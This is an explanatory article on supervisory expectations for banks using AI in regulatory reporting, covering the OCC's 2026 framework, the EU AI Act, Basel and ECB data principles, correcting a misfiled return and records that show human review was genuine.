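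In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, requires each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the production and integrity of its regulatory reporting. If the bank breaks the reporting rules, the PRA can penalise that manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, so a wrong field alone wouldn't be enough. Good records therefore help the manager, as they help the company in the American case.

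### What American supervisors look for in human review

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The accompanying bulletin is titled *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), which is the US government's new name for AI. In the framework, OCC (2026) suggests that controls could be stronger where a failure would do more harm, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is.

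AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations under the OCC's supervisory framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a bank generally remains accountable when another company develops or hosts its AI, including AI in a vendor's product that the bank may not know about.

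The same article lists four things a reviewer may need: expertise, information, capacity, and the authority to reject, change or stop what the system does. For the Harlow loan, the reviewer needs to know what a nondepository financial institution is. They also need the loan agreement and the current reporting instructions, about two minutes for the field, and permission to hold up the return if the classification is wrong. A firm that gives two reviewers ten days to check 10,000 fields has probably not provided enough capacity, since they have only 43 seconds per field.

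The OCC recognises that high volumes of approvals can undermine oversight. Morrison Foerster lists operating volume among the factors that may determine how much human involvement a use of AI needs. A second summary, in the National Law Review, adds that approval that amounts to little more than clicking a button may not count as meaningful oversight.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners can't issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem, just because the bank departed from the framework. Since 2 November 2026, issuing one has required either an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). A seriously wrong Call Report could meet the first test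 because the law requires banks to file accurate ones. A careless review that hasn't yet let a serious error through might meet neither test.

The OCC also gives examples of AI uses in four risk tiers, but does not include regulatory returns among them. An AI system that extracts fields for a person to approve seems closest to the third tier, moderate risk, which covers decision support with mandatory human review, such as summarising documents for credit memos. But if the firm files 5,000 high-scoring fields without anyone reviewing them, its use of AI for those fields no longer fits that description. Crowell & Moring warn that a bank may have to substantiate any human review that its risk assessment relies on.

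They also quote the OCC as saying that activity outside a system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If the bank approved its system only to extract loan terms and someone later let it choose the line in the return as well, examiners could object before anyone found a wrong line.

American guidance on model risk covers other parts of the process. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, excludes generative AI, AI agents, simple arithmetic, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that extracts loan terms, or most validation rules. It probably does cover an anomaly detector that predicts a range for each value, since the detector applies statistics to produce quantitative estimates. The guidance isn't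 enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### The EU AI Act and other European expectations

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. But the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include regulatory reporting. The financial uses on the list are credit assessments of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing for their life or health insurance. Article 14 therefore probably doesn't cover a system that reads company loan agreements for a return. It would be relevant if the bank also used the system to score individual borrowers.

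The duties don't apply yet, even for the listed uses. EU legislation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Banks were relieved by the delay (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026).

The EBA's 2026 statements on human review are general. In its autumn risk report, it said the benefits of AI depend on effective implementation, sound governance and human oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026). This is less specific than the OCC's four needs and does little to help a bank decide how many reviewers to hire.

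The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights set a more demanding standard in September 2026, though for automated decisions rather than returns. It concluded that having a person present isn't enough, and that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs the practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a British government department but was writing in a personal capacity. A bank that applied the committee's standard to returns would have a reason to use independent extraction for the most important fields.

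### Duties that apply with or without AI

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published its principles on risk data in 2013, before banks had language models. It wrote them for the largest international banks, mainly with internal risk reports in mind. Under the principles, banks should be able to produce accurate, complete and timely risk data, both in normal times and in a crisis. They should also reconcile the data with their accounts and apply controls as strong as those for accounting data.

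Under the principles, banks should largely automate aggregation to reduce errors, and have extra safeguards where they rely on manual work and spreadsheets. Using AI doesn't in itself breach the principles, but a bank can't meet them just by adding a person to the process.

The ECB's 2024 guide sets similar expectations for the banks the ECB supervises directly, including for their supervisory returns. The ECB expects these banks to make members of the management body responsible for data quality, give data named owners, trace data from source to report, and have a separate function validate the process. The guide isn't legally binding either, but it describes what the ECB looks for when it applies binding rules.

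Under these expectations, a bank would ask of the Harlow loan who owns the mapping rule, which document supports the value, and who besides the rule's author has tested the rule. The bank should have the answers regardless of whether an employee or a language model wrote the rule.

Supervisors also seem to be paying more attention to results. Mondaq's *Looking Back To Navigate Forward*, a legal review of European supervisors' annual reports for 2025, predicts that supervisors will judge firms more on demonstrable outcomes that are comparable across firms and less on the volume of documentation.

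### Correcting a filed return

Suppose a bank discovers the misplaced rental-company loans in late August 2026, after it has filed its returns for 31 March and 30 June.

The bank should first keep the error out of the September return. It should switch off the faulty mapping rule but keep a copy of it, along with the prompts, the model version and the review logs. Otherwise a software update could make it impossible to find out what happened. Until the bank has a tested replacement, someone who knows the instructions can classify the borrowers by hand.

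The bank then has to find every affected field and period. It should start by checking everything the rule classified, because the 150 loans may not be the only mistakes. If the rule classified 1,200 loans, checking them all at two minutes each takes 40 hours. The check might also find errors in the other direction, such as a private credit fund listed as an ordinary business.

Other schedules and returns need checking too. If some of the 150 loans are overdue, they may also be miscategorized in the schedule of past-due loans. The subsidiary bank's Call Report probably contains the same mistake as the holding company's return.

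The bank works backwards to find the first wrong return. In this example, employees mapped the loans in December and the AI system took over in the first quarter.

| Item 9.a ($ millions) | As filed | Correct | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 0 |
| 31 March 2026 | 1,900 | 1,300 | 600 |
| 30 June 2026 | 1,950 | 1,320 | 630 |

A correct December total is reassuring, but two errors that cancel out could also produce it. The date the rule was first used is better evidence of when the problem began.

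Finding the cause means explaining both why the system made the error and why nobody caught it. Here, the system misapplied a definition, the reviewer didn't open the instructions, and a colleague attributed the alert on item 9.a to the revised definitions. If the bank corrects only the rule, another misread definition could get through the same way.

Whether the bank must refile depends on how serious the error is. Under the Federal Reserve's instructions, a company must file an amended FR Y-9C when it or the Federal Reserve discovers significant errors or omissions, and it may face supervisory action if it files the amendment late. Under the Call Report instructions, regulators may require an amended report when a significant error puts an item on the wrong line, or when an error in recognising or measuring transactions is material for that bank.

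The rental-company loans show why a misplaced item needs its own test. The error makes item 9.a 46% too high in March, and it would be hard to argue that this is insignificant, because supervisors use that line to follow lending to non-bank financial firms. But the error doesn't change total loans or income, and it doesn't change the capital ratio if both types of loan carry the same risk weight. A bank that looked only at those figures would conclude that the error was harmless.

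The bank should tell its supervisor about the problem before it has all the details. In the United States, it would contact its regional Federal Reserve Bank. British rules require a bank to notify the PRA immediately when it learns that information it provided may be materially false, misleading, incomplete or inaccurate. The bank must say what was wrong and why, and give the correct figures, sending any details it doesn't yet have as soon as possible afterwards. In the example, the bank could report the problem with item 9.a in August and supply the final amounts once it has checked all 1,200 loans.

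The amended returns for March and June then go through all the validation rules and reconciliations, and an officer signs them again. Software should list every difference between the old and new versions. If none of the loans was overdue, only two line totals in each return should change, by equal and opposite amounts, so any other difference needs an explanation.

Finally, someone who didn't write the new rule should test it. They can start with the four test cases for item 9.a described earlier, then test a sample of real loans and check the rule again when the bank prepares the September return. The OCC makes a similar recommendation for AI failures that harm customers. Banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and independently verify that they have corrected it, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Without such a test,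 the error could recur, as the FCA has seen happen at firms that had supposedly fixed theirs.

### Two British penalties for misreporting

In December 2021, the PRA fined Metro Bank about £5.4 million over its capital returns between May 2016 and January 2019. The bank had applied the wrong risk weights to some loans secured on commercial property and some loans to landlords. When it corrected them, its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank needs, rose by about £900 million. The PRA found that Metro's governance, controls and resources for this reporting were inadequate.

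This was a large-scale mapping error. A reviewer could have matched every loan balance to its agreement and still missed it, because the mistake was in the category that determined the risk weight.

The PRA fined Standard Chartered £46.55 million in the same month, after the bank made five errors in reporting a measure of its dollar liquidity in 2018 and 2019. One error occurred because someone entered a positive amount in a spreadsheet where the bank expected zero or a negative number. A simple range rule could have caught it. The PRA also penalised the bank for a lack of openness, because it had reported one error only after a four-month internal investigation.

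Neither case involved AI, so they don't show how a supervisor would treat an error made by a language model. But the failures the PRA described, such as weak controls and slow notification, don't depend on who or what produced the wrong number.

### Records that show the review was real

A signature shows who approved a return and when, but it shows little about what that person checked. The OCC prepared its framework with the help of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. A bank that could give its examiners only a similar statement would have trouble proving its review was effective.

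| Record | Problem it can reveal | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each field | A reviewer approved 500 fields in 15 minutes, or 1.8 seconds each | A document can stay open while the reviewer does something else |
| Evidence viewed | The reviewer never opened the reporting instructions | People can look at an error and not notice it |
| Changes made, with reasons | The reviewer approved every value | An accurate system leaves few values to change |
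| Rejections, and what happened next | A manager overruled each rejection to meet the deadline | Some rejections are false alarms |
| Measured detection rate | The reviewer finds copying errors but few mapping errors | The planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |

The first two records are better evidence of a poor review than of a good one. Nobody can compare a value with a credit agreement in 1.8 seconds, but the circuit-board experiment suggests that a longer time with the right page open proves little. If a firm rewards long viewing times, some people will also learn to leave documents open.

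Changes and rejections are more informative when the firm knows roughly how many errors to expect. Suppose earlier sampling put the error rate at 1%, and a reviewer approves 1,000 randomly chosen fields without changing any. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance that none of the fields contained an error is about one in 23,000. Either the AI system has improved a great deal or the reviewer is missing errors.

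Only the detection rate directly measures how well the reviewer finds errors, and the firm should record how many planted errors the rate is based on.

The bank needs some other records to reconstruct a mistake later. The National Law Review recommends keeping the inputs, sources, approvals, overrides and system changes behind important outputs. The law firm Steptoe's list in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) includes test results, defined limits on what the system may do alone, and records of incidents and the bank's response. For the rental-company loans, the bank would also need the version of the reporting instructions that the reviewer had open, because the definitions changed in 2026.

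The bank should probably keep these records for longer than the three years that the FR Y-9C instructions require. The US government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and a company that has deleted its review logs may find it hard to prove that an error was inadvertent.
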